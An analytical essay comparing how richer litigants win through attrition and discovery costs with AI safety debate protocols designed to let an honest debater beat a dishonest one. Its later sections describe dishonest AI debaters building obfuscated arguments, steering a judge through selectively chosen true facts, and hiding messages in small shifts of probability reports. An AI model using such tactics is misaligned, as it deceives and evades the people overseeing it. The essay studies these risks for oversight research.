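Stronger parties may win more often because the law favours them. The basic rules of a market economy protect property and written contracts, and much of administrative law protects the government's ability to act. When the right answer is unclear, judges look to the purposes behind the rules, and those purposes may favour a bank or a tax office even if its lawyers are mediocre. Juries may also bend the law at trial out of sympathy for the underdog. If so, a higher court that simply applied the law would more often reverse decisions that went against the stronger party. But since the Populist movement of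 the late nineteenth century, reformers have passed many laws to protect workers, debtors and consumers, so it is hard to say whom the law favours overall.

Another explanation is that judges prefer the stronger side, perhaps without noticing. Wheeler and colleagues point out that few judges come from working-class families, and that about a third of the state supreme court judges in their sample between 1900 and 1970 had been public prosecutors. But many had to win elections, and voters may like a judge who sides with the individual against the corporation. Judges' politics seem to matter more in higher courts. Lee Epstein and colleagues (2012), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, cite a survey of earlier research in which ideology influenced votes about twice as strongly in the US Supreme Court as in the federal courts of appeals, and they found its influence weaker still in trial courts.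 Many tests of Galanter's thesis use appeals, where this explanation is most plausible.

A winning record can also reflect how a court chooses its cases. The state supreme courts that Wheeler and colleagues studied upheld the lower court's decision about 60 percent of the time. West Virginia's court, which could refuse appeals that showed neither a likely error nor an important legal question, upheld only 44.8 percent. Appellants there won more often because the court had already rejected many of the weak appeals. If governments and large companies bring a larger share of their appeals in such courts than individuals do, their record as appellants will look better for that reason alone.

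A fourth explanation is that delay helps whoever holds the disputed money, rich or poor. According to Wheeler and colleagues, many of the benefits that Galanter attributed to wealthy parties belong to defendants of any kind, who can make a plaintiff wait and pay for a lawsuit by refusing to give in. A small debtor who contests a claim can often get a rich creditor with a good case to accept less. Galanter himself observed that tenants on a rent strike could threaten to demand jury trials, though the threat works only if enough of them act together. In a study that compares rich defendants with poor plaintiffs, an effect of being the defendant may therefore be mistaken for an effect of wealth.

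### Choosing cases as an advantage

Galanter would count selection as part of his explanation, not an alternative to it, because choosing which cases to fight is one of the nine advantages on his list. Whether the firm with 100 claims gained anything by choosing depends on what it paid to settle the others. Suppose each strong claim would bring $10,000 at trial. If the firm settled 40 of them for $10,000 each, it saved some legal fees but otherwise gained nothing. If the claimants were short of money and took $6,000 each, the firm saved another $160,000, and its resources clearly changed the outcome. It wins 83 percent of its trials either way. The sceptics are right that the win rate does not measure the firm's advantage, but the firm may still have gained one through its settlements.

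Galanter's figures on the US Supreme Court suggest one way to tell selection from other advantages. The Solicitor General decides which of the federal government's defeats to take to that court, and approved only about a tenth of the possible appeals. The government's opponents appealed nearly half of their defeats. Yet the government won about 70 percent of the appeals it brought, hardly more than the two thirds that appellants won in general. Its win rate was much further above the norm when someone else appealed. It won 56 percent of those cases in the mid-1960s, while parties defending an appeal usually won only about a third.

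A party can choose which appeals to bring but not which appeals others bring against it, so its success in defending appeals is better evidence of an advantage in court than its success in bringing them. Wheeler and colleagues also compare parties this way, but they caution that some opponents, such as people appealing criminal convictions, may bring more hopeless appeals against a government than anyone brings against a private party. This is less of a concern in the Supreme Court, which turns away most hopeless appeals, than in a court that must hear every appeal.

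The most useful evidence would cover settled cases as well as decided ones. David Studdert and Michelle Mello did perhaps the best such study, in Klerman and Lee's view, in 2007. They had experts read the files of malpractice claims and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Claims that involved an error went to trial 10 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for those that did not. So the parties settled good claims more often, as the firm in the example did. The same method could test for an advantage directly. If equally strong claims brought smaller payments from repeat players than from defendants who are rarely in court, the selection of cases for trial could not explain the difference.

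Selection may also be weaker in some kinds of case than in others. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, returned to the New York injury claims and found that the average settlement was close to the average result of a decided case. The distribution of settlements also looked much like that of court awards. This may mean there was little or no selection, at least by the value of the claim, although they show that modified versions of the usual models can fit the data too.

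Researchers have to measure both lawyers and judges' preferences to separate their effects. Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, counted how many earlier appeals each lawyer had handled. The median was 19 for lawyers arguing for the federal government and 5 for those arguing for large corporations. They found that better lawyers accounted for part of repeat players' success, and that repeat players still had an advantage after controlling for the judges' ideology. This is evidence against the view that judges' politics fully explain the advantage, but weaker evidence against the view that the selection of cases explains it, because somebody had chosen to appeal every case in the data.

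Experience is hard to separate from the kind of company that has it, which was Lempert's complaint about research on repeat players. Chandrasekher and Horton (2019) studied this problem using 4,570 arbitration awards in *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration*. Earlier studies had found that companies that arbitrate more than once win more often than those that arbitrate only once, even after controlling for other factors. If experience is the reason, a company should do better in its fiftieth case than in its first, whereas if the reason is something else about the company, such as its contracts or its money, it should do well from the start. Researchers can measure what a lawyer adds by using a lottery for free legal help, because chance, rather than the strength of the case, then decides who gets a lawyer.

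## The case that the richer side wins by exhausting its opponent

A party with a good case can still lose if it runs out of money before anyone decides who is right. Its opponent then wins by attrition, without needing a better argument or a friendly judge. Win rates leave out most of these victories, because the exhausted party usually settles cheaply or gives up long before trial.

### How trial costs change a settlement

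Suppose a small supplier sues a large customer for $100,000 over a cancelled order and has a 60 percent chance of winning, so the claim is worth $60,000 on average. A trial would cost the supplier $30,000 and the customer $10,000. As in the injured driver's case, the two can settle anywhere between what the supplier would expect to keep after a trial ($30,000) and what the customer would expect to lose ($70,000). If they settle at the midpoint, the customer pays $50,000. With equal trial costs, the midpoint would have been $60,000.

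Now suppose the customer threatens to demand ten years of the supplier's records. The demand would cost the customer another $5,000 and the supplier another $25,000. The supplier would then expect only $5,000 from a trial, and the customer would expect to lose $75,000. The midpoint falls to $40,000, even though the supplier's chance of winning is still 60 percent.

Cooter and Rubinfeld (1994), in *An Economic Model of Legal Discovery*, give a general formula for this. If both sides agree on the value of the claim and settling costs nothing, it simplifies to

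settlement = *V* + (*D* − *P*) / 2

where *V* is the average value of the claim, *D* is the defendant's cost of a trial and *P* is the plaintiff's. Each extra dollar of cost to the plaintiff lowers the settlement by 50 cents, and the settlement matches the merits only if the two sides' costs are equal. The 50 cents depends on the assumption that both sides bargain equally well. A customer who could hold out for the whole benefit of avoiding a trial would pay barely more than $5,000.

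The threat works only before the supplier incurs the costs. Once it has spent the $25,000 on finding records, settling can't save that money. The rest of the case costs what it did before, and the midpoint goes back to $50,000. So the customer needs the supplier to believe the threat in advance. Cooter and Rubinfeld note that this requires either a way to commit to the extra discovery or a reputation for toughness that is worth protecting in later cases. Usually only a repeat player can have such a reputation.

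Money already spent does matter if the supplier can run out of it. If a trial would cost more than $60,000, the supplier would lose money on average, so the customer has no reason to take the threat of a trial seriously. But a supplier with only $40,000 in cash can't pay for a trial that would cost $55,000 with the extra discovery, even though the trial would be worth slightly more than that. A customer who knows this can offer far less than $40,000 to settle.

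Cooter and Rubinfeld seem too optimistic in thinking that contingency fees should largely solve the problem by letting someone else put up the money. They compare the system to a perfect capital market, where anyone with a worthwhile claim could find the funds to pursue it. But a lawyer working for a third of the recovery could expect at most $20,000 from trying this case and would have to put in $30,000 of work, even if the customer made no extra demands.

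Poorer parties can also use the cost of litigation against richer ones. Elliott (2018), in *How We Got Here*, cites a 2005 study of job discrimination claims, which estimated that an employer spends at least $4,000 answering a charge filed with the federal agency and at least $75,000 taking a lawsuit as far as summary judgment. The study concluded that it almost always makes business sense to settle for $4,000, even if the claim has no merit. An employer's wealth doesn't change that calculation, though it helps in a long fight, which the employer can afford and the worker often can't.

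### When spending changes the odds

So far the supplier's chance of winning has stayed at 60 percent however much anyone spends. In practice, a party that can afford more research and better experts may also become more likely to win. A simple formula can illustrate this:

chance of winning = *m·x* / (*m·x* + (1 − *m*)·*y*)

Here *x* is what one side spends, *y* is what its opponent spends, and *m* is the merit of the first side's case, from 0 to 1. If both spend the same amount, the first side's chance of winning equals *m*, so with a merit of 0.7 it wins 70 percent of the time. If the opponent spends four times as much, the first side wins about 37 percent of the time.

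The formula rests on strong assumptions. Only the ratio of spending matters, so being outspent by $4,000 to $1,000 does as much harm as being outspent by $400,000 to $100,000. Doubling one side's spending always doubles its odds, but in reality a tenth expert probably adds much less than the first. A dollar helps the side that is wrong as much as the side that is right, though true claims may be cheaper to prove. A side that spends nothing always loses, even with a perfect case.

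The result depends heavily on these assumptions. In the table, "extra spending yields less" means using the square root of each side's spending, and "merit counts for more" means squaring *m* and 1 − *m*.

| Version of the formula, with *m* = 0.7 | Equal spending | Outspent four to one |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 70% | 37% |
| Extra spending yields less | 70% | 54% |
| Merit counts for more | 84% | 58% |
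| Both changes | 84% | 73% |

The side with the better case becomes the likely loser in the basic version but remains the favourite in the other three, though being outspent still lowers its chances. But even in the basic version, a side with a merit of 0.95 wins 83 percent of the time when outspent four to one, so money does the most harm in close cases.

Outspending an opponent is also an expensive way to win. Suppose $100,000 is at stake, the plaintiff's case has a merit of 0.7, and each side spends $10,000. The defendant expects to lose $80,000, including its own costs. If it spends $40,000 instead, the expected award falls from $70,000 to about $37,000, but its total expected loss is still about $77,000, so the extra $30,000 saves it about $3,000 overall. The customer in the earlier example cut the settlement by $10,000 with a threat that would have cost $5,000 to carry out. So unless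 a party can reuse the work in later cases, making the opponent spend may well pay better than spending more on its own arguments.

### Cheap to raise, expensive to answer

Litigants usually make an opponent spend money by making the case more complex. A defence expert can list ten other possible causes of an injury in a short report, and the plaintiff's expert then has to rule out each one. A lawyer can add a defendant to a complaint in one paragraph, and the new defendant then needs a lawyer. *The Virtues of Complexity*, a response to an essay by the federal judge Victor Marrero, repeats Marrero's long list of such steps. The list includes overlong complaints, motions with little hope of success, unnecessary questioning of witnesses, and "discovery about discovery", in which the parties investigate how they carried out discovery.

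But much of the complexity comes from the dispute itself. A case about whether a chemical caused a cancer needs scientific experts even if both sides want to keep it cheap. A party adds complexity to impose cost when it takes a step mainly because the opponent will have to pay to answer it. Cooter and Rubinfeld offer a test for discovery that can be used more widely. They call a request misuse if it costs the two sides together more than it adds to the value of the requesting side's case, and abuse if that side knows this.

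Suppose the supplier's claim is worth $60,000 and a motion to dismiss it costs each side $5,000. *The Virtues of Complexity* puts the chance that a motion like this succeeds at 25 to 30 percent. At 25 percent, the motion would save the customer an average of $15,000 in damages, which is more than the $10,000 the two sides spend on it. It therefore passes the test, although it will probably fail and then look like a waste of money. If the chance were only 5 percent, the motion would save the customer an average of $3,000 and cost the customer $5,000. The customer would then need another reason to file it, which might be that the supplier has to spend $5,000 too.

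The richer side may also prolong a case without intending to exhaust its opponent. Defence lawyers who charge by the hour earn more from a longer fight, and their clients may not know which steps the case needs. Lahav (2018), in *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse*, quotes a saying among plaintiffs' lawyers, "You have to feed the tiger first", meaning that defence lawyers must be allowed to earn fees before they will settle. The extra work exhausts a poor opponent just as quickly even if its only purpose is to raise those fees.

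Often nobody can tell in advance whether a discovery demand is excessive. In the 1990s, injured children sued a juice company over apple juice contaminated with *E. coli*. As Lahav recounts, the US Army had inspected the plant months before the outbreak and sent the company a letter saying its sanitation was inadequate. The company did not hand over the letter in discovery, and the children's lawyer learned of it only from an anonymous voicemail. A demand for all of the company's letters about hygiene might have looked like harassment until someone found that letter. In lawsuits over faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars, an expert for the plaintiffs worked out why the switch failed before the company did. Nobody could have shown at the start that the expert's inspection would be worth its cost.

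Complexity can defeat the poorer side even when nobody added it on purpose. If a dispute requires $50,000 of work from each party, a plaintiff with $40,000 can't finish it, and the judge has no misconduct to punish. AI researchers worry about something similar in debates, where one side may make an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal flaw that takes too much work to find.

### Imposing costs through discovery

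John Setear, then a defence analyst at RAND, developed the theory of discovery as a weapon in a 1989 article that compared discovery to nuclear deterrence. In a passage that Elliott quotes, Setear distinguished the "informational" benefits of a discovery request, which come from what the requesting party learns, from its "impositional" benefits, which come from the cost to the party that has to answer. Under the American presumption that the answering party pays, a request can be worth making for its impositional benefits alone.

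Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued in a reply to Setear's article the same year that the party asking for documents always knows better than the judge whether it needs them. Legitimate and abusive requests look alike, so he thought the threat of punishment was "hollow". He proposed making the requesting party automatically pay the other side's costs, because a party can't gain by threatening to impose costs on itself. According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, he also pointed out that courts in continental Europe can investigate one issue at a time and move to the second only if the plaintiff proves the first, whereas in American cases nearly all discovery comes before the trial.

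Easterbrook wrote that the tactic belongs to "big-stakes cases between substantial litigants", and that people of modest means rarely take part in cases with voluminous discovery. If he was right, the theory has little bearing on the injured driver. Shepherd (2016) sees more danger to plaintiffs. In *Failed Experiment*, he argues that more plaintiffs probably lose or never sue because of defendants' burdensome requests than win because of secret documents, but he gives no count of either group.

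Lahav objects that Easterbrook cited no evidence for his claim that trial judges exercise little control over discovery. The Supreme Court nevertheless relied on that claim in 2007 and 2009 decisions that made it easier for defendants to have a case dismissed before discovery begins. Lahav also points out that the Court worried only about costs to defendants, though an employer facing a discrimination suit can just as easily demand the worker's private e-mails and a psychological examination. No one knows how often either side makes such demands, but Lahav thinks they are unlikely to be a problem in most cases.

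The party answering a discovery request can also burden its opponent. In *Modern Discovery Practice*, a panel discussion, the federal trial judge Royce Lamberth (Lamberth, Cooley and colleagues, 1997) described a sex discrimination suit by prison guards against the District of Columbia. The guards asked for the names of witnesses who knew about the case. The city missed its deadline and eventually produced 1,000 names. Two paralegals had spent two weeks copying out every name in the documents and testimony, including those of dead people. Diane Cooley, a plaintiffs' lawyer on the same panel, said a tobacco company suing a television network had produced its documents on strong-smelling red paper that was impossible to photocopy.

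These examples complicate Easterbrook's remedy. Cooter and Rubinfeld warn that if the requesting party has to pay, the answering party may inflate the bill, for instance by hiring a more expensive lawyer or wasting time on the search. They expect courts to limit this by shifting only reasonable costs. Elliott thinks they still exaggerate the danger, because a broad request is an easier way to impose costs than a padded bill, and judges already review bills whenever they award legal fees.

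Making the requester pay for everything would create a more serious problem for a poor plaintiff, because the side with less to hand over would pay most of the cost. Cooter and Rubinfeld therefore propose that the answering party pay up to a fixed limit and the requesting party pay the rest. In their example, answering the plaintiff's requests costs $2,000 and answering the defendant's costs $1,000. With a limit of $1,500, the plaintiff pays $500 towards the defendant's search, so each side pays $1,500 in total. Courts would have to base the limit on similar past cases, because a party that could change the limit by requesting more would again have a reason to request too much.

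### Retaliation

The main objection is that an opponent can retaliate. In the earlier example, the supplier could threaten to demand the customer's records in return, also spending $5,000 to impose $25,000 in costs on the other side. If it did, a trial would cost the supplier $60,000 and the customer $40,000, and the midpoint would return to $50,000. If both foresee this, neither has much reason to make the first demand.

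There is some evidence that litigants respond in kind. Shepherd analysed survey data on discovery from 1963 and found that a party who received 53 requests tended to send 53 back. Complicated cases produce more requests on both sides anyway, but his model controlled for fifteen other influences on the amount of discovery. Retaliation evidently did not deter everyone, since in about 15 percent of the cases in that survey, litigants believed their opponent was using discovery to harass them. *The Virtues of Complexity* describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to attack and both end up worse off.

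Retaliation also protects the supplier less than the midpoint suggests, because matching an opponent's threats works only for a party that could afford to carry out its own. With trial costs of $60,000, the supplier would gain nothing on average by going to trial, so any further demand from the customer would make its threat to sue empty. A supplier with only $40,000 couldn't pay for a trial.

It also fails if the attacker has little to lose from a counterattack, as when a person with few documents sues a large company. A repeat player may accept heavy costs in one case to protect its reputation. And a party that asks for documents has to pay someone to read them, so a rich opponent can answer a retaliatory request with more documents than the other side can afford to review.

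### Sanctions and deadlines

Judges can punish abuse by ordering a party to pay the other side's legal fees, excluding its evidence or even deciding the case against it. But appeals courts often overturn severe penalties. Lamberth concluded that the list of 1,000 names was a game and barred the city from calling any witnesses to the facts. The appeals court reversed him because he had not considered whether a milder penalty would be enough. It was his second such reversal in a year. Easterbrook, on the same panel, said that judges were "not nearly hard enough on discovery violations".

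A litigant may gain more from abuse than it loses to a mild penalty. Goodyear withheld test results from a family suing over a tyre, and their lawyer learned of the tests only after the family settled. In 2017 the Supreme Court limited the family's compensation to the legal fees the misconduct caused. Lahav considers this too little to deter a company from hiding damaging evidence. Judges also find it hard to punish steps the rules allow, such as a weak motion or a broad but relevant request.

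Judges might do better to stop excessive discovery before it happens. Rule changes in 1980 and 1983 were meant to make them do so, but according to Shepherd the changes had little effect, partly because judges felt they knew too little about a case to say what discovery it needed. Moss (2009) argues that proportionality rules fail to curb excess and also block evidence that good cases need. In many districts a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge, now handles discovery disputes first. As *Discovery Dark Matter* points out, the loser can ask for a review, which adds to the other side's costs.

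Fixed limits require less knowledge of the case. Elliott favours a firm trial date and a cap on written questions, because both force a party to choose what it most needs. Some federal courts, known as "rocket dockets", go further. In the Eastern District of Virginia, judges set strict deadlines, limit witnesses and exhibits, and rarely grant extensions. The median case there ends in just over a year.

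A cap on witnesses or questions restrains a rich party as much as a poor one, and a firm trial date limits how long either can drag out the case. But *The Virtues of Complexity* reports that rocket dockets may make cases more expensive, because each side needs a team large enough for trial from the start. A company can put twenty lawyers on a case for six months, while a lawyer working alone may need two years to do the same work.

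## The case that debate rules can protect an honest side with less compute

Researchers who design AI debates can write the rules from scratch, whereas a court has to work with whatever lawyers the parties can afford. For some debate rules, researchers have proved how much work an honest debater must do to beat a dishonest one. In the most favourable result, the honest side can win with limited compute even if its opponent has unlimited compute. But each result has conditions, some of them demanding.

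### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

An honest debater can win with a single objection that the liar can't answer. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a simple game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. The players can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. An honest player might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to claim that the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. The honest player then points out that a blade of grass would continue above or below the spot. Each new lie has to fit everything around it, and eventually the players disagree about a single pixel that one of them can reveal. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult when the players knew the game.

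A photograph is an easy case because the honest player can see at a glance what is true. Refuting a lie may be much harder when finding the truth takes a lot of work.

### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for debate. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The rules require it to say how many there are in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 in the lower half and 73 in the upper half, so if the debater's two figures add up to 170, at least one of them is false. The opponent points to a false one, the debater has to split that half in two, and so on. After about ten splits only one number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime, rather than count all the primes.

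They proved that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Polynomial memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Without an opponent to point out errors, the same judge could only confirm answers that come with an easily checked solution.

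The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which can take an enormous amount of compute. In the example, the opponent has to identify which half contains the false figure, so it has to count the primes itself. For a range up to a 200-digit number, the judge would need to follow only about 660 splits. But the number of steps in the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite is roughly the square root of the range, or about 10¹⁰⁰, which is more than any computer could perform.

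So this result covers the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters, but not one between the two debaters. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's internal workings. They thought this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute", a qualification that turned out to be important.

### When the flaw is too expensive to find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal flaw that was very hard to find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could only say there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong in either case.

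Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the tactic emerged naturally in these experiments, and they think some kinds of debate are likely to lead to it. Physics debates between people can't show how often AI systems would use the tactic, but a small example shows why a debater would benefit from it.

A claim might rest on ten subclaims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for three levels, with exactly one false claim among the 1,000 simple claims at the bottom. As in the prime-counting debate, the debaters follow only one path from top to bottom, so the dishonest debater has to write only ten subclaims in each round, or 30 in all. The honest debater has to choose which subclaim to challenge in each round. If it can't tell where the flaw is, it has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly each time, and a one in 1,000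 chance of reaching the false claim.

| Levels | Subclaims the dishonest debater writes | Places where the flaw could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 60 | 1,000,000 |

If writing a subclaim takes a minute and checking a simple claim takes ten, the three-level argument takes half an hour to write and up to 167 hours to search. Each further level adds ten minutes to the writing time and multiplies the search time by ten. The argument is an extreme version of the defence expert's list of ten other possible causes.

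The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either. A quick mathematical test can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime because nothing from 2 to 31 divides it, nothing from 32 to 61 does, and nothing from 62 to 92 does. The test shows that at least one of these statements is false, but not which one. With a number this small, anyone can find by trial that 89 divides it. But if the number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time, so both debaters would know that the argument was wrong and neither could say where. Letting the honest debater see its opponent's internal workings would not help, because they don't contain the location of the flaw.

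### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided obfuscated arguments by requiring one debater to write out its whole argument. In the simplest version, one debater answers the question and the other critiques.

1. The answering debater writes down every step of its work, from the question to the answer.
2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong, or accepts the answer.
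3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong the critic wins, and otherwise the answering debater wins.

Suppose the task takes a million steps. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must not follow from the earlier ones, and an honest critic can find it by doing the million steps itself and comparing. A dishonest opponent with a billion times as much compute could look for the most confusing place to put the error, but it can't make a wrong step right or hide the error in a longer argument than the task calls for. If the answer is right, a dishonest critic has no wrong step to name, however long it searches.

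The honest side provably needs only about *T* log *T* steps of computation, where *T* is the number of steps the task itself takes. For a million steps, this is around 20 million, ignoring constant factors. The dishonest side gains nothing by using exponentially more. The proof relies on cross-examination, in which the debaters and the judge can question separate copies of a debater that can't see each other's answers. The judge can also look up single entries instead of reading the whole record.

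This is the strongest protection against unequal compute in the literature, but it works only if the honest side has a minimum amount of compute. An honest critic that can check only 100,000 of the million steps has a 10 percent chance of finding a single error in a random place. It is in much the same position as a plaintiff with $40,000 in a case that requires $50,000 of work.

The rules also have to allow for disagreement between people. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step is to decide whether a certain study has a clear methodological flaw. The answering debater predicts what share of people would say it does, perhaps three quarters. If the critic objects, human raters answer the question, and the answering debater wins if the actual share is close enough to its prediction.

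For this version to work, the final answer must not be too sensitive to small changes in such judgments. A number *K* measures this sensitivity. If no judgment shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by no more than about *K* points. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of *K* but not with the length of the task. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol's constants require roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. These constants were presumably chosen to make the proof simple, so a practical version might need far fewer ratings.

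The other conditions are mostly about skill. A person must be able to check each step, and the debaters must be able to write the whole argument out. An AI system may reach an answer by a shortcut that it can't explain briefly. If the version that people can check is a thousand times longer than the system's own reasoning, the honest side needs enough compute to produce the long version. Both debaters also have to predict human judgments very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and his colleagues admit may be asking too much. And when the task is to find a solution to a hard problem, the proof counts only the compute needed to defend the solution, so the rules don't help an honest debater that isn't clever enough to find one.

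The proof also does not cover unequal information between the debaters. Both start with the same question and instructions, both can predict what people would say, and neither holds hidden evidence like the letter that the juice company did not hand over. In 2018, Irving and colleagues made the related point that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if no one ever reveals the coin.

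### Prover-estimator debate

Much of the original idea's appeal was that it required examining only one short path through a very large argument, and writing out the whole argument loses that advantage. The 2025 paper attempts to recover it. Its central idea is that an honest debater shouldn't have to find the flaw if it can say how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. Similarly, a code reviewer who can't find a bug may still have good reason to doubt a program and ask for more tests.

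One debater, the prover, answers the question, and the other, the estimator, says how likely the answer is to be right. They then repeat the following steps.

1. The prover breaks the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim to examine next, and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

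In each round, the rules compare the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. The prover gains points if the two differ in the direction it predicted and loses points if they differ in the opposite direction. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's new estimates.

Suppose a main claim depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, the honest debater had to pick the false one and would fail nine times out of ten. An honest estimator can instead say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90 percent chance of being true. These figures are consistent because exactly one of the ten is false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, and the estimator's figure for it is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover uses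 the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little from a flaw it can't locate.

But an estimator could also spread doubt over a correct argument. The protocol can tell the two situations apart only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues measure this with a number *ρ* (rho). If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

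chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 published studies on it support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66, or about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is about 4. If only 50 studies support the claim, one wrong study is enough and *ρ* is 50. An argument that needs every one of its 99 subclaims to be true has a *ρ* of 99. Long mathematical proofs are usually like this, so an honest prover may lose even when its proof is correct. The 2025 paper suggests having computers check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest.

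When an argument is stable and the honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly, it can expect a positive score against any estimator, however much compute the estimator has. The prover may lose points in early rounds, but each round is worth *ρ* times as much as the one before, so it more than recovers them once the estimator contradicts itself or a human judgment.

An honest estimator needs more compute than the dishonest prover. The proof allows it to consult the prover's own abilities up to a number of times that grows in proportion to

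*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / *η*²

where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round, *n* is the length of the question, *d* is the number of rounds and *η* (eta) is the error it may leave. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this effort comparable to the opponent's. That is fair as complexity theorists use the word, since the cost doesn't explode as questions get longer. In practice it could be very large. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The error also has to be small compared with the honest prover's guaranteed reward, which is only 1/256 if *ρ* is 4 and there are three rounds after the opening claim. Dividing by the square of that adds a factor of more than 65,000. These are upper limits, and a real estimator might do well with much less, but nobody has shown that it could.

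The proof also shows only that a good estimator of this size exists, not how to find one. It uses a procedure that nobody could run because it needs the true answers at every step. The hope is that training will find one anyway. Even then, the honest estimator is only safe on average over many questions and may lose on some. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found the error, joined as authors, and helped publish a corrected version in July 2026.

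### How few human judgments are enough

Human time is usually more expensive than compute, so two papers from 2026 ask how little of it a debate needs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits (single yes-or-no entries) the judge has to read. The debate works much like doubly-efficient debate, and the judge reads only the name of the disputed step and three entries to check it. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most

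log₂(*s*) + 3

bits, which is about 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The judge can't do much better than this, because if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, any method requires reading about 20. They proved that the number stays this small, growing only with the logarithm of the question's length, for essentially every problem that debate can settle efficiently.

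These figures, which make the judge's job look easy, assume debaters with unlimited compute. The paper leaves open whether they would stay as low if the debaters' compute were limited. Like the 2018 PSPACE result, it addresses the inequality between a busy judge and powerful debaters, and it does not help a debater that is weaker than its opponent.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol than prover-estimator debate for the same stable arguments. The answering debater breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to a few errors. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues from there until it reaches one simple claim, which a person judges.

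In the example with 66 supporting studies, if the main claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be false. A critic that knows nothing about the studies and picks one at random has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. If the answering debater claims only 50 out of 99, the critic wins without checking any studies, by showing that a single error would change the result. An honest debater whose claim rests on a narrow majority would lose the same way. Li and his colleagues consider the restriction natural, because an argument built from fuzzy human judgments shouldn't depend on any one of them.

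With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Running the debate 300 times would give about a 99 percent chance of catching it and take 300 human judgments, one per run. Checking every bottom-level claim in a three-level argument where each claim has 99 subclaims would take 970,299 judgments.

These rules improve a weaker critic's position because it needs to understand how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are false. They therefore protect it against an opponent with more skill as well as one with more compute. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. But an honest answering debater still has to solve every subclaim and find a stable way to divide the question.

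Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better without new assumptions. Any method that treats human judgment as a black box, asking it questions without seeing how it works, needs on the order of *ρ* to the power *d* judgments, where *d* is the number of levels. This count includes the honest critic's own predictions of what people would say, so the result doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge may check only one step but the honest critic has to work through all the others.

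Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AI models with the same computational abilities, one of which is truthful. The objection about equal abilities is fair to the 2018 proposal but not to doubly-efficient debate, in which the dishonest side may be far stronger. The objection about truthfulness applies to every protocol described so far, because two debaters that both prefer to lie can't keep each other honest. Their alternative uses a single AI system, which has to prove its answer to the judge. It works if the answer would stay the same when a small share of the human judgments were wrong, because the judge can then check a sample of them. In their most efficient version, the number of judgments is proportional to one divided by that share. Using one system avoids the inequality between debaters, but only for questions whose answers can tolerate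 such errors. They cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation that depends on human judgment.

### Correct verdicts and chosen facts

All of these guarantees concern whether the right side wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that a debater can win honestly and still use the debate for another purpose. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance was the cause, which nobody has asked about. If many defects would prove the bridge unsafe, the debater can choose the ones that suggest neglect, and so control what else the judge learns while making only true statements and winning a correct verdict.

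Hidden messages have been studied in doubly-efficient debate, where the answering debater reports a probability at each step. The rules have to tolerate small errors, since even an honest debater can only estimate the probabilities. A debater can therefore encode a hidden message by shifting all its reports slightly up or down. If the shifts are small enough, its chance of winning barely changes, but the information in them accumulates roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

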